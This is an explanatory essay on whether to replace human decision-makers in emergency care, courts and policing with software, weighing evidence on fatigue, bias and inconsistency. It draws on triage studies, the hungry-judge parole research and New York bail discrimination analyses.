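# Removing the human from emergency medicine, courts and policing: fewer errors against the loss of protective judgment

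## What does it mean to remove the human from emergency care, courts and policing?

Automation in emergency care, courts and policing gives software part of a decision about a particular person that a nurse, doctor, judge or police officer would otherwise make. The software ranges from simple scoring formulas to face-matching systems and large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that can answer questions and draft decisions. Removing the human means full automation, the most extreme form, in which the system's output takes effect without anyone reviewing or deciding the individual case. People still choose the data, set the thresholds and sign the contract for the system.

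Supporters of removing the human point to professionals who are tired, biased and inconsistent, while opponents cite the nurse who acts on a worry that no protocol covers, or the judge who is lenient for a good reason.

### The decisions and the people who make them

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Two ways to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (sorting patients by urgency) | Triage nurse, sometimes with a physician | A heart attack waits an hour; a sprain takes the bed |
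| Diagnosis | Emergency physician | Sepsis passes for flu; a healthy patient undergoes needless treatment |
| Discharge or admission | The physician responsible for the patient | A sick patient goes home; a well one fills a ward bed |
| Bail | Judge or magistrate | A harmless defendant sits in jail; a dangerous one walks out |
| Verdict | Jury, judge or magistrates | An innocent person's conviction; a guilty person's acquittal |
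| Sentence | Judge or magistrates | Too harsh; too lenient |
| Stop | Police officer | An innocent driver loses an hour; a drunk one drives on |
| Citation (a ticket or fine) | Police officer, or an office that handles camera images | The wrong driver pays; a reckless one does not |
| Arrest | Police officer, sometimes on a judge's warrant | The wrong person spends a night in a cell; the right one disappears |
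| Force | The officer on the scene | Somebody who posed no threat dies; an attacker kills |

Triage is quick. In *Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors*, a study of tertiary hospitals, nurses took 1.41 minutes on average to choose a category, compared with averages of 2.6 to 5.9 minutes in earlier work. The study recommends two to five minutes. The category determines how long a patient should wait. On the Australasian Triage Scale, which a hospital in Nepal uses according to *Factors Associated With Prolonged Emergency Department (ED) Length of Stay (LOS)*, a Category 1 patient should see a doctor immediately, and the maximum waits for the other four categories are 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes.

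The nurse's triage category is the first of several judgments. At a teaching hospital described in *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*, the nurse records the complaint and vital signs, then a triage physician takes a short history, forms a working diagnosis and orders the first tests. A different physician later does the full examination and decides whether the patient stays. Emergency physicians do this work while switching often between tasks. *Teaching and evaluating multitasking ability in emergency medicine residents* cites time-and-motion studies that found about ten interruptions an hour, and one in which consultants performed 101 separate tasks an hour.

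Courts vary far more, from contested trials that can run for weeks to the Single Justice Procedure in England and Wales, in which one magistrate decides minor cases in private, on written evidence alone. Irish Legal News' *England: Pensioner convicted through dystopian fast-track procedure* describes a woman whom a magistrate convicted this way over an allegedly uninsured car. She had written to the court that she believed she had cover, but the magistrate never heard her speak. The licensing agency later said it would seek to overturn the conviction if a registration error turned out to be the cause.

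Police officers have the least time and often no colleague to consult. An officer may have a second or two to decide whether to use force, and any review comes afterwards. Software is now entering street policing as well. According to the ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* (2026), a statement from Britain's data protection regulator, forces were exploring a phone app that officers could use to compare the face of someone they had stopped with a watchlist.

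### From advice to full automation

In the most limited form of removal, a person still makes the decision and treats the software's advice as one consideration among others. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues of one such tool. With its help, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

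Police in Western Australia use live facial recognition, which compares passing faces with a watchlist, on similar terms. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, says an alert alone is not grounds for arrest there. It also reports that cameras in the force's 2026 trial scanned more than 905,000 faces and raised 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. The force published this as an error rate of 0.0009 per cent of faces scanned, but officers act on alerts, and nearly 4 per cent of those were incorrect.

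Approval gives the machine a larger role, because it drafts a decision that takes effect only if a person approves it. This is usually called having a human in the loop, and a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation is called an override. Half a dozen civil judges in Los Angeles County began working this way in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). A tool called Learned Hand condenses hundreds of pages of motions and drafts a tentative ruling, which the judge must review and edit before adopting. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objected that a draft seen before the judge has taken a position "greatly influences what the judge's position should be".

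A system that only advises can still leave the human merely approving its decisions. In September 2026, Abu Dhabi launched a court platform whose recommendations do not bind the judge, according to the state news agency WAM's report *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department launches first phase of Judicial AI Platform* (2026). But in criminal cases the tool both recommends a decision and drafts the judgment, so a busy judge might do little more than sign it.

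Full automation also removes the person who signs off on the decision. A fully automatic defibrillator analyses the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock without anybody pressing a button. A speed camera system is fully automated if fines go out without an officer looking at the images. For courts, the Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980* (2024) accompanied draft regulations for automatic online convictions, which would let an adult who wants to plead guilty to a listed minor offence accept the conviction and a standard penalty on a website. Legal Futures' *Computer says ‘guilty’* reported that the ministry insisted nobody would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm". This is partly fair, because the penalty comes from a published list and no model predicts anything, but no magistrate would consider the case.

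By late 2026 replacement had not gone far. Machines mostly advised, and they decided alone only in narrow tasks like these. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies and still wanted trials across several hospitals before any routine use. The Los Angeles pilot still mainly covered civil cases, although CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reported that the contract included a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate divisions. The British government's programme for police AI covered more facial recognition and a good deal of paperwork, in the form of disclosure, case files and transcripts, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*. Even in face matching, people made most of the identifications in London. Software accounted for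 2,126 of the 10,431 suspects' images that the Metropolitan Police identified in the year to March 2025, according to figures in New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Human control can be weaker in practice than the formal position suggests, though. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, summarised a police inspectorate report which found that some officers treated match scores as entirely accurate and made no further inquiries, which leaves the person they visit little way to tell the software's advice from a decision.

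### Six terms and one case

In an invented case, an officer stops Dana late on a Friday as she drives her mother to hospital well above the speed limit. Her mother is having a heart attack but says only that she feels "just off".

Suppose the officer may lawfully warn Dana, report her for speeding or arrest her. The officer reports her and lets her drive on. This freedom to choose among permitted actions is **discretion**, and English law tolerates a good deal of it. Mondaq's *Lessons For AI Use By Public Authorities In Divisional Court’s Decision* explains that, in a 2026 case about facial recognition in London, the court held that a broad power can be lawful provided its scope and conditions are clear.

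At the hospital her mother's readings look normal, and the protocol would place the mother in Category 4, with a wait of up to an hour. That would be an **error**, a decision that the facts show to be wrong. This kind of error is called under-triage, which means rating a patient as less urgent than she is. Guarding against it makes the opposite mistake more likely. In the scenarios that Ashour and El-Banna modelled, AI-assisted triage missed 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits but raised 45 to 120 more false alarms.

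Now suppose that four nurses assess the mother separately and that the right answer is Category 2. Two of them say 2 and two say 4. Their average is 3, one step too low in urgency, and if that shift recurs with patients like her it is **bias**, a systematic error in one direction. The scatter around the average is **noise**, unwanted variation between decisions on like cases. If one treats the categories as plain numbers, the two add up exactly:

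mean squared error = bias² + variance

The nurses' squared errors are 0, 0, 4 and 4, which average 2. The bias is 1, its square is 1, and the variance is 1. Software that put every such patient in Category 3 would halve the error. Software that put them all in Category 4 would also have no noise, but its error would be 4, twice that of the nurses. Making decisions consistent therefore reduces error only if the consistent answer is close enough to the right one.

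**Protective judgment** is a departure from a rule, protocol or recommendation that prevents harm to the person concerned or to others. A nurse exercises it by looking at a mother's grey face, setting the protocol aside and choosing Category 2. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, argues that automated systems can be good at finding someone at risk of a heart attack and still fail the woman who says she is "just off".

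Weeks later Dana admits the speeding. She owes the standard fine, but the magistrate halves it because of why she was in a hurry. This is **mercy**, which means treating someone less severely than the rule allows, for reasons particular to that person. Dana is guilty, so the magistrate is not correcting an error, and the smaller fine need not prevent any further harm.

### Two arguments about the same freedom

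The argument for removing the human is that fewer people would be harmed by wrong decisions. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) covers a study in which an OpenAI model, given patients' profiles and histories, reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for physicians. That is a difference of 120 patients in every thousand. Judges can differ from one another by much more. *AI, Judges and Judgement*, by the former British justice secretary Robert Buckland, cites one American judge who granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another who granted it to 88 per cent. If a system makes fewer such errors, keeping the human means accepting preventable deaths and detentions. The system will still make mistakes, but it only has to make fewer than the people it replaces. The advocate Saai Sudharsan Sathiyamoorthy,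 writing in The New Indian Express, concedes to its supporters that an LLM does not tire by the end of the day or carry irritation from one case into the next.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a model's diagnostic scores to replacing the doctor. The scores come from a test that supplied the model with patient information. Semafor quotes a start-up chief as saying that ignoring such models borders on "malpractice", but the remark was about second opinions, which leave the doctor in place.

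In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Fordham Law Review, 2024), Solove and Matsumi call this the "Awful Human Argument". They accept that people are biased, impulsive, slow and limited in experience, but deny that these flaws show that algorithms decide better. They argue that humans and algorithms do different things, so replacing one with the other changes the decision itself.

Solove and Matsumi argue that software favours what can be counted, so it leaves out much of what explains a person's life. Emotion can spoil a decision, but it can also alert the person deciding to something that matters. Some decisions also have no right answer. Whether a defendant committed the crime is a question of fact, but the proper length of a sentence depends on what punishment is for. A model may predict reoffending, but its prediction does not determine how much reoffending should count. Solove and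 Matsumi even see some benefit in inconsistency, because a prejudice that one judge applies unevenly does less damage than the same prejudice applied to everyone.

Sathiyamoorthy makes a related point from administrative law. An official with discretion may adopt a policy but must remain willing to hear the individual and depart from it. Lawyers call this the rule against fettering discretion. Sathiyamoorthy argues that because a trained model's answers are fixed before a case arrives, its work is closer to legislating than to judging.

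The essay's complaint about counting has aged less well than its point about sentencing. The complaint applies better to a risk score built from a few variables than to an LLM, which can read a nurse's free-text note that the patient "looks grey". The point about sentencing does not depend on the technology. The essay establishes that something of value may be lost, but not that human deciders reliably supply it.

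Both arguments can be right, because the same discretion can prevent some harms and cause others. Buckland recalls a Lord Chief Justice telling newly trained judges not to lose sight of their humanity, because experience of life, as well as legal training, shapes discretion. Experience of life presumably also contributed to the gap between the judges at 5 and 88 per cent. The nurse who moved Dana's mother up the queue because her face was grey might, the next night, leave a man at the back because he smells of drink, and miss a bleed on his brain. In both cases she trusts an impression over the protocol, and a system that stops her from doing so prevents the rescue as well as the mistake. Forbidding departures from protocol saves lives only if they harm more people than they save, and that balance may differ between emergency medicine, courts and policing.

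## How much error comes from fatigue and overload?

Software does not get tired, but this only helps prevent mistakes caused by tiredness. Even the total number of mistakes in American emergency departments is disputed. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson, Badihian et al., 2022), a review of 279 studies for the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), estimated that 5.7 per cent of visits end in a wrong diagnosis, 2.0 per cent lead to harm as a result, and 0.3 per cent lead to death or permanent disability. Across 130 million visits a year, that comes to 7.4 million misdiagnoses and about 370,000 serious harms, including 250,000 deaths.

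### One death in Ottawa

The headline rates come from three small studies, with 1,758 patients between them.

The 5.7 per cent combines a Spanish rate for patients whom doctors sent home with a Swiss rate for patients whom they admitted. At the Spanish hospital, 250 of 32,523 patients came back within 72 hours with the same complaint, and the first diagnosis turned out to be wrong for 20 per cent of them. Among 250 patients who did not come back, it was wrong for 4 per cent. Because so few returned, the rate for everyone sent home is close to the lower figure:

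0.8% × 20% + 99.2% × 4% ≈ 4.1%

A Swiss study followed 755 patients from the emergency department onto the wards. For 93 of them (12.3 per cent), the hospital's final diagnosis differed from the first one in a way that mattered. The review's average of 5.7 per cent gives these admitted patients a weight of about a fifth. Weighting them instead at 12.4 per cent, the share of American visits ending in admission that the review uses elsewhere, would lower the average to about 5.1 per cent.

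The harm figures come from two hospitals in Ottawa, where researchers followed 503 patients for two weeks in 2004. Ten of them (2.0 per cent) suffered preventable harm from a diagnostic error, and one of the ten died of a tear in the aorta that doctors had recognised too late. The national estimate applies that death rate of 0.2 per cent to all 130 million visits, which gives roughly a quarter of a million deaths. But the researchers recruited only in the areas for more urgent cases, while the 130 million visits include minor cases such as sprained ankles.

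The American College of Emergency Physicians and eight other organisations objected to the review before it was published. In their *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*, they complained that neither Spain nor Switzerland had residency training in emergency medicine at the time. According to MDedge's *Emergency physicians take issue with AHRQ errors report*, they asked the agency to delay publication. They also argued that an emergency department's job is to find and treat what might kill the patient, and that the final diagnosis often cannot be made on arrival, so a later change of diagnosis is not an error.

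*An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* (2023), published in the college's magazine, ACEP Now, went through the studies one by one. It reported that residents and doctors from other specialties saw nearly 90 per cent of the patients in the Spanish department, and that only 2 per cent of patients had a CT scan. The Swiss investigators had written that they were studying discrepancies, not errors. ACEP Now (2023) also pointed out that an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval around the single Canadian death runs from 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. Newman-Toker and colleagues had called that interval implausibly wide and replaced it with a "plausible range" of half to double their estimate, which the magazine called a made-up statistic.

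The reviewers replied that they had never relied on one death alone. In a letter to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Freeman's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*, they wrote that they had "triangulated data from multiple sources". A misdiagnosis death rate of 0.2 per cent would account for 6.7 per cent of deaths after an emergency visit, which is within the range of 5.2 to 13 per cent found in autopsy studies.

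This support is weaker than it sounds. Part of it comes from the records of Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, which show that 0.12 per cent of patients over 65 died within a week of being sent home with a diagnosis that was not life-threatening. That figure counts deaths from every cause, in an age group with a higher death rate than most. The Swiss figures give a rate of only 0.07 per cent if all the deaths occur among admitted patients. When the lead researcher of the Ottawa study later searched the records of 13,495 visits to the same two hospitals, the death rate was 0.0074 per cent, which would mean about 9,600 American deaths a year. Record searches miss people who die at home or in another hospital, so that number is surely too low, but the toll could still be a small fraction of 250,000. Susan Peterson, one of the review's authors, conceded that the lack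 of American studies is "a huge gap in the literature", as Advisory Board (2022) reported.

None of this shows how much error fatigue causes. The Spanish study could not, because it matched its comparison patients to the others on work shift and on how full the department was. That made the comparison fairer but also removed the differences that would have shown whether tired or overloaded doctors make more mistakes.

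Some of the errors in the review have little to do with tiredness. Doctors missed 1.5 per cent of heart attacks but 56 per cent of spinal abscesses, which are rare and easy to mistake for ordinary back pain. In one trial, emergency teams correctly diagnosed 9 of 68 patients whose dizziness came from harmless inner-ear disorders. A specialist given a brief history and a recording of each patient's eye movements correctly diagnosed 50 of them. More rest would not have closed that gap, but better training or a machine that reads eye movements might.

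### Long shifts and full departments

The strongest trials of doctors' working hours come from intensive care, not emergency departments. In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (2004), Landrigan and colleagues randomly assigned first-year doctors at a Boston hospital to either a traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, or a schedule without such shifts. Observers followed the doctors and recorded what they did. Doctors made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule, compared with 100 on the other. They also made 5.6 times as many serious diagnostic errors on the traditional schedule, though these were few in both groups.

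A larger trial by some of the same researchers found the opposite. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020) compared long shifts with shifts of at most 16 hours in six American children's intensive care units. Doctors made serious errors more often on the shorter shifts, at 97 per 1,000 patient-days against 79. But each doctor also looked after more patients on those shifts, 8.8 on average against 6.7, and the difference in errors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. A hospital that cuts hours without adding staff may therefore replace fatigue with overload. Neither trial separates the effect of shift length from that of working at night, since a 24-hour shift always includes a night.

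The signs of fatigue are subtler outside hospitals' most acute wards. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) cites studies in which clinicians prescribed more unnecessary antibiotics and ordered fewer cancer screenings as the working day went on. Both are easy choices; writing a prescription, for example, is quicker than explaining to a patient with a cold why she is not getting one.

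Crowding may kill more people than tiredness does, but often through delay rather than error. *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department and all-cause 30-day mortality* (Jones and colleagues, 2022) used the records of more than five million patients admitted to English hospitals. The death rate rose steadily with waits of more than five hours after arrival, with an estimated one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours. The study is observational, so the patients who waited longest may have differed in ways the records do not show. If the estimate is roughly right, much of the harm comes from a shortage of ward beds, which even perfect diagnosis would not fix.

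### The hungry judges

The best-known evidence on tired decision-makers comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. A late-morning snack and a lunch break split each day into three sessions. A prisoner's chance of a favourable ruling was about 65 per cent at the start of a session, fell close to zero by the end, and returned to about 65 per cent after the break. The researchers suggested that judges who have made many decisions in a row fall back on the easiest one, which is to leave the prisoner in prison.

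The size of the effect made other researchers suspicious. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, put it at almost two standard deviations. The psychologist Daniel Lakens remarked that if hunger affected people this strongly, society would fall into "minor chaos every day at 11:45". An experiment in 23 laboratories on the same kind of mental exhaustion had found an effect of only 0.04 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

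Two other researchers, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and won 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for prisoners with one. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took lawyers into account, but they did not report whether it shrank.

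Glöckner showed that scheduling alone could produce much of the fall in favourable rulings. He simulated a judge who never tires and hears 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36 per cent deserve a favourable ruling. As in Israel, favourable rulings take longer, averaging 7.4 minutes against 5.2 for unfavourable ones. The judge works for up to an hour. If she can tell that the next case will not fit, perhaps because the file is thick, she takes her break and hears it afterwards.

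Suppose she has five minutes left. Only 12 per cent of the favourable cases are short enough to fit, but 46 per cent of the unfavourable ones are. Among the cases she can still hear, the favourable share is therefore

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

The parole rate is down from 36 per cent, although the judge has treated nobody more harshly. Prisoners with good cases get parole after lunch instead, which also raises the rate at the start of the next session. Danziger and colleagues had made the decline within each session steeper by dropping the last 5 per cent of cases, because cases that run over time are more often decided in the prisoner's favour.

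The simulation's sessions start at about 45 per cent rather than the observed 65, and it is especially poor at explaining the high rate first thing in the morning, when no case is left over from an earlier session that day. It also assumes the judge or her staff have some idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say they did not. Without that foresight, the simulated drop is only about 15 percentage points. Glöckner concluded that scheduling could account for a fall of 15 to 45 percentage points, and that any effect of exhaustion was probably small.

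### Arraignments, traffic tickets and Ramadan

If tired judges tend to choose the easier decision, the same pattern should appear in other courts. Shroff and Vamvourellis looked for it in 96,318 arraignments, the first hearings after an arrest, in a large American city. The judge at an arraignment either releases the defendant or sets conditions, usually bail. Few defendants can pay bail on the spot, so a defendant given bail generally goes to jail.

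Release rates fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 in the morning, a drop similar to the Israeli result, but most of it came from changes in the cases, such as the charges and the defendants' records. After adjustment for these, the release rate was about 6 points lower at 1 pm than at 10 am, with a similar decline before dinner. There was no decline in the sessions after lunch or after dinner. The release rate was only 0.5 points higher in the half-hour after lunch than in the half-hour before it, a difference well within chance. This lack of recovery after an hour's break does not fit the theory that breaks restore tired judges.

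Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, found a clearer pattern in the traffic courts of Pulaski County, Arkansas. Judges dismissed around 30 per cent of charges at the start of a session and under 18 per cent at the end. The arraignments the researchers watched took about a minute each, and the easiest decision is to let the officer's charge stand.

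Time of day made no difference at trials, which last an hour or two, and it did not affect the size of fines. The trial result is less certain than the effect at arraignment, because only 1,793 charges went to trial. But the contrast makes sense. A judge at arraignment has a minute per case and has to rely on shortcuts, and a mistake there does less harm, since the driver can still contest the charge at trial. The researchers also admitted that they could not prove fatigue was the cause, because a judge who has just dismissed several charges might simply feel it is time to uphold one.

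By contrast, judges who really were hungry became more lenient. Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023), in *Ramadan Fasting Increases Judicial Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India*, studied about half a million criminal cases. During Ramadan, observant Muslims neither eat nor drink from dawn to sunset, and the length of the fast varies with latitude and season. Courts assign cases to judges at random. For each extra hour of fasting, Muslim judges were about 10 per cent more likely to acquit, while non-Muslim judges showed no such change. Higher courts were also about 5 per cent less likely to reverse the Muslim judges' decisions for each extra hour, and the defendants did not go on to commit more crimes.

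The result is less firm than the sample size suggests. Wu (2026), in *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction of "Ramadan Fasting Increases Leniency in Judges"*, reran the original code and got the same numbers. In the Pakistani data, the effect also held under different control variables, but it lost statistical significance when Wu allowed for rulings in the same month being similar for other reasons. Judges who sit in the same month fast for similar lengths of time, so thousands of rulings may provide much less independent information than their number implies. Wu still considered the main finding robust.

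Even if the study is right, it does not isolate the effect of hunger. Ramadan is also a time of prayer and self-restraint, and a judge may acquit because she is thinking about forgiveness. The study does contradict the simple claim that hunger makes judges harsher. But it still implies that similar cases get different results depending on whether they are heard during Ramadan.

People have long cited the Israeli study to argue for automation. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for example, answered worries about biased algorithms by saying that judges' decisions are far less favourable just before lunch. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, warns against this use. He argues that if courts look that arbitrary, almost any machine seems like an improvement, and nobody asks what new errors it would bring. He imagines Israeli legislators handing parole decisions to an algorithm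 because of the study. They would have taken on new risks without fixing an existing problem, because much of the pattern may have come from the order of the cases. He also worries about trust in the courts, and reports that German far-right populists have cited the hungry-judge finding to demand less funding for the judiciary.

Chatziathanasiou goes further than the evidence when he concludes that, on what is known, there is no such effect. Glöckner left room for a small one, and the Arkansas figures are hard to explain away entirely. But Chatziathanasiou is right about the argument for machines, because it depends on a large effect, and the claim of a large effect has not held up.

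### Tired police officers

The best evidence on sleep in police officers comes from *Sleep Disorders, Health, and Safety in Police Officers* (Rajaratnam and colleagues, 2011). The researchers screened almost 5,000 officers in the United States and Canada, and 40 per cent tested positive for at least one sleep disorder, most often sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. In monthly questionnaires afterwards, 34 per cent of officers with a sleep disorder reported uncontrolled anger towards a suspect or member of the public, compared with 28.5 per cent of the others. Those with a disorder also more often reported serious administrative errors (18 per cent against 13) and falling asleep at the wheel (14 against 9).

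These are the officers' own reports, and an officer who sleeps badly may be unwell or unhappy for other reasons that also shorten his temper. An officer who loses his temper does not necessarily hit anyone.

Amendola and colleagues (2011) avoided part of this problem in *The Shift Length Experiment* by randomly assigning 275 officers in Detroit and in Arlington, Texas, to shifts of 8, 10 or 12 hours for six months. They found no significant differences in performance or safety, which they measured partly in simulators, but officers on 12-hour shifts felt sleepier and less alert. Those on 10-hour shifts slept more and worked much less overtime than those on 8-hour shifts. The trial was far too small to detect a change in something as rare as a shooting. Tiredness may make wrongful force more likely, but neither study shows that it does.

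### Rest or replacement

Evaluations should compare a machine with rested humans as well as tired ones, because rest is often the cheaper remedy. In emergency care, the trials support ending 24-hour shifts, provided that hospitals hire enough staff to cover the gaps. Software that wrote notes and followed up on test results could lighten each doctor's load, much as having fewer patients would, without making any decisions. Preventing deaths from crowding would mainly require more beds.

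There is less to gain in courts. If fatigue explains the whole 6-point fall in the American arraignments, and the fall is steady from 10 am to 1 pm, then on average about three in every hundred defendants in those hours would be denied release because of it, and none in the afternoon. That effect is far smaller than the gap between the asylum judges who approved 5 and 88 per cent of Colombian applicants. Traffic arraignments are the best candidates for automation on grounds of fatigue, since they are quick and repetitive, and a driver who loses can still go to trial. Hemrajani and Hobert propose the more modest steps of limiting how long a judge may sit, with limits like those for lorry drivers, and recording when each hearing starts and ends, which most courts do not do.

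Police forces could begin by testing officers for sleep apnoea, which is treatable, and by limiting overtime. A machine could take over some of the paperwork at the end of a long shift, but the officer would still have to drive home tired.

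## How much error comes from bias and inconsistency?

Even when well rested, a judge may treat Black defendants more harshly than white ones, and two judges may decide the same case differently. Bias and inconsistency could therefore be a better argument for machines than fatigue is. They are also hard to measure, because real cases are never identical. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) reports that New York City judges released 76.7 per cent of white defendants before trial between 2008 and 2013, but only 69.5 per cent of Black defendants. The judges may have been biased, or the Black defendants may have been more likely to miss court or commit another crime, or both.

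### Separating bias from real differences

Comparing defendants with the same charges and criminal records shrinks the gap in New York, but the smaller figure is too high if judges know something about a defendant's risk that the data leave out, and too low if the records themselves are biased. Where police arrest Black residents more readily, those residents collect longer records, and a judge who gives records too much weight penalises them again. The comparison misses this penalty because it only matches people with equal records.

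A better method uses courts that assign cases to judges at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. The table gives invented figures for one such judge, who hears 100 white and 100 Black defendants.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would behave if released | 70 | 60 |
| Of these, the judge releases | 63 (90%) | 48 (80%) |
| Would miss court or face a new arrest | 30 | 40 |
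| Of these, the judge releases | 12 (40%) | 12 (30%) |
| Total released | 75 | 60 |

The raw gap is 15 percentage points. If the judge had treated Black defendants as she treats white defendants who would behave in the same way, she would have released 70 of them:

0.9 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 70

That is still five fewer than the 75 white defendants, because more of the Black defendants would have got into trouble, and the remaining ten-point gap comes from bias.

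A researcher can count how many of the people this judge releases later miss court, but can't see how the people in jail would have behaved if released, so the totals of 30 and 40 are unknown. This is the problem of **selective labels**, where an outcome is visible only for people who received one kind of treatment. Randomly assigning cases to judges offers a way round it. If another judge releases almost everyone, about 30 per cent of her white defendants and 40 per cent of her Black defendants will miss court. Those rates also apply to the stricter judge's defendants, because random assignment gives both judges the same mix of people.

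An outcome test looks at the defendants whom a judge only just decides to release. If she holds Black defendants to a stricter standard of risk, those she narrowly releases will miss court less often than the white defendants she narrowly releases. Equal rates of missed court dates suggest that she applies the same standard to both groups.

But a judge can pass this test and still discriminate. Suppose she knows the averages of 30 and 40 per cent but little about the man in front of her, so she rates him a higher risk because he is Black. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Her estimates of risk are accurate and she applies the same standard to everyone, yet she jails more Black defendants who would have caused no trouble. American law forbids bail judges to do this, even when race carries some information about risk.

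Sometimes an independent record shows what people did, and researchers can compare it with the official's decision. This works best for simple rules such as a speed limit.

### Bail in New York

Arnold and colleagues applied the random-assignment method to 595,186 cases and 268 judges. A rota assigns judges to courtrooms, and hearings follow so soon after arrest that lawyers and police can rarely predict who will preside. No judge released everyone, so the researchers extrapolated from the most lenient judges to estimate that about 35 per cent of white and 44 per cent of Black defendants would miss court or face a new arrest if released.

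Among defendants who appeared in the same courts at the same times, judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants. Differences in risk explained 2.6 points of this gap. The other 4.2 points were a gap between white and Black defendants of equal risk. To close that 4.2-point gap, judges would have had to release about 2,609 more Black defendants a year or detain about 2,609 more white defendants.

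The result depends on the extrapolation but is not very sensitive to it. Two other ways of extending the trend gave a larger figure of 5.4 points. For the bias to disappear, the true rate among Black defendants would have to be about 52 per cent, making the racial difference in risk almost twice the researchers' highest estimate. Some checks that allowed judges' behaviour to change over time gave similar figures but were too imprecise to rule out zero.

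New arrests are also an imperfect measure of new crimes. If police rearrest Black people more readily, the method overstates their risk and so understates the bias. The researchers found a similar gap when they counted only missed court dates. That measure is less prone to this problem, and missing court was the only risk bail judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

None of this reveals a judge's motives. Results from a further model with stronger assumptions suggested that both statistical discrimination and racial bias in the narrower sense (prejudice or false stereotypes) contributed. Software that predicts risk accurately would remove the false stereotypes but could still discriminate statistically.

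About 87 per cent of the judges released white defendants more often than equally risky Black defendants, but the size of the gap varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. It was smaller among lenient judges and new appointees. A judge with a large gap in the first half of her cases tended to have one in the second half, so chance does not explain all of the variation. Solove and Matsumi argued that uneven prejudice does less damage than prejudice applied to everyone. In New York the prejudice varied in size, but most judges showed it, so a Black defendant was unlikely to be assigned a judge who did not.

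Race aside, assigning judges by rota added a good deal of noise to release decisions. If a defendant's judge was one percentage point more lenient in her other cases than others in the same court, his chance of release rose by 0.96 points, for reasons unrelated to his charge or record. The gap between the asylum judges at 5 and 88 per cent suggests far more inconsistency, but it measures noise only if both heard similar applicants.

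The New York judges also seemed to differ in how well they judged risk, not only in how strict they were. Among judges who released similar shares of defendants, some released noticeably more people who later got into trouble. Telling every judge to release 73 per cent of defendants would therefore equalise their release rates without making them choose the same people.

### Heart attacks

Emergency doctors face selective labels too, since a patient who isn't tested for a heart attack has no test result. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors could look for a blocked heart artery by ordering a stress test, in which staff monitor the heart while it works hard, or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries and injects dye. They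 ordered one or both after 2.9 per cent of visits. About one in seven tested patients went on to have a stent or bypass surgery.

The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, using only information available when the patient arrived, and then checked its predictions on patients it had not seen. Doctors had tested many people who were likely to gain almost nothing. In the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, testing cost about $1.35 million for each year of life saved. The average for all tests was $89,714, which looks reasonable, so the waste cannot be seen from the average alone. If the hospital had set a limit of $150,000 per year of life saved, it could have dropped 62 per cent of its tests.

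Doctors had also left many high-risk patients untested. Only 38 per cent of patients in the group with the highest predicted risk had a test. The doctors may still have been right, because they had information that the model lacked, such as how the patient looked and the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5 per cent of those patients, including all the highest-risk patients whom doctors had not tested. A study that relied only on the original model would therefore have exaggerated the doctors' mistakes.

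Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead looked at what happened to the untested patients. In the riskiest group, 15.6 per cent died, suffered a dangerous heart rhythm or received a late diagnosis of a blockage within 30 days. Common clinical rules recommend considering a test when that risk reaches 2 per cent. The riskiest group made up only 0.15 per cent of untested patients, but the rate was above 2 per cent for the riskiest 6.9 per cent.

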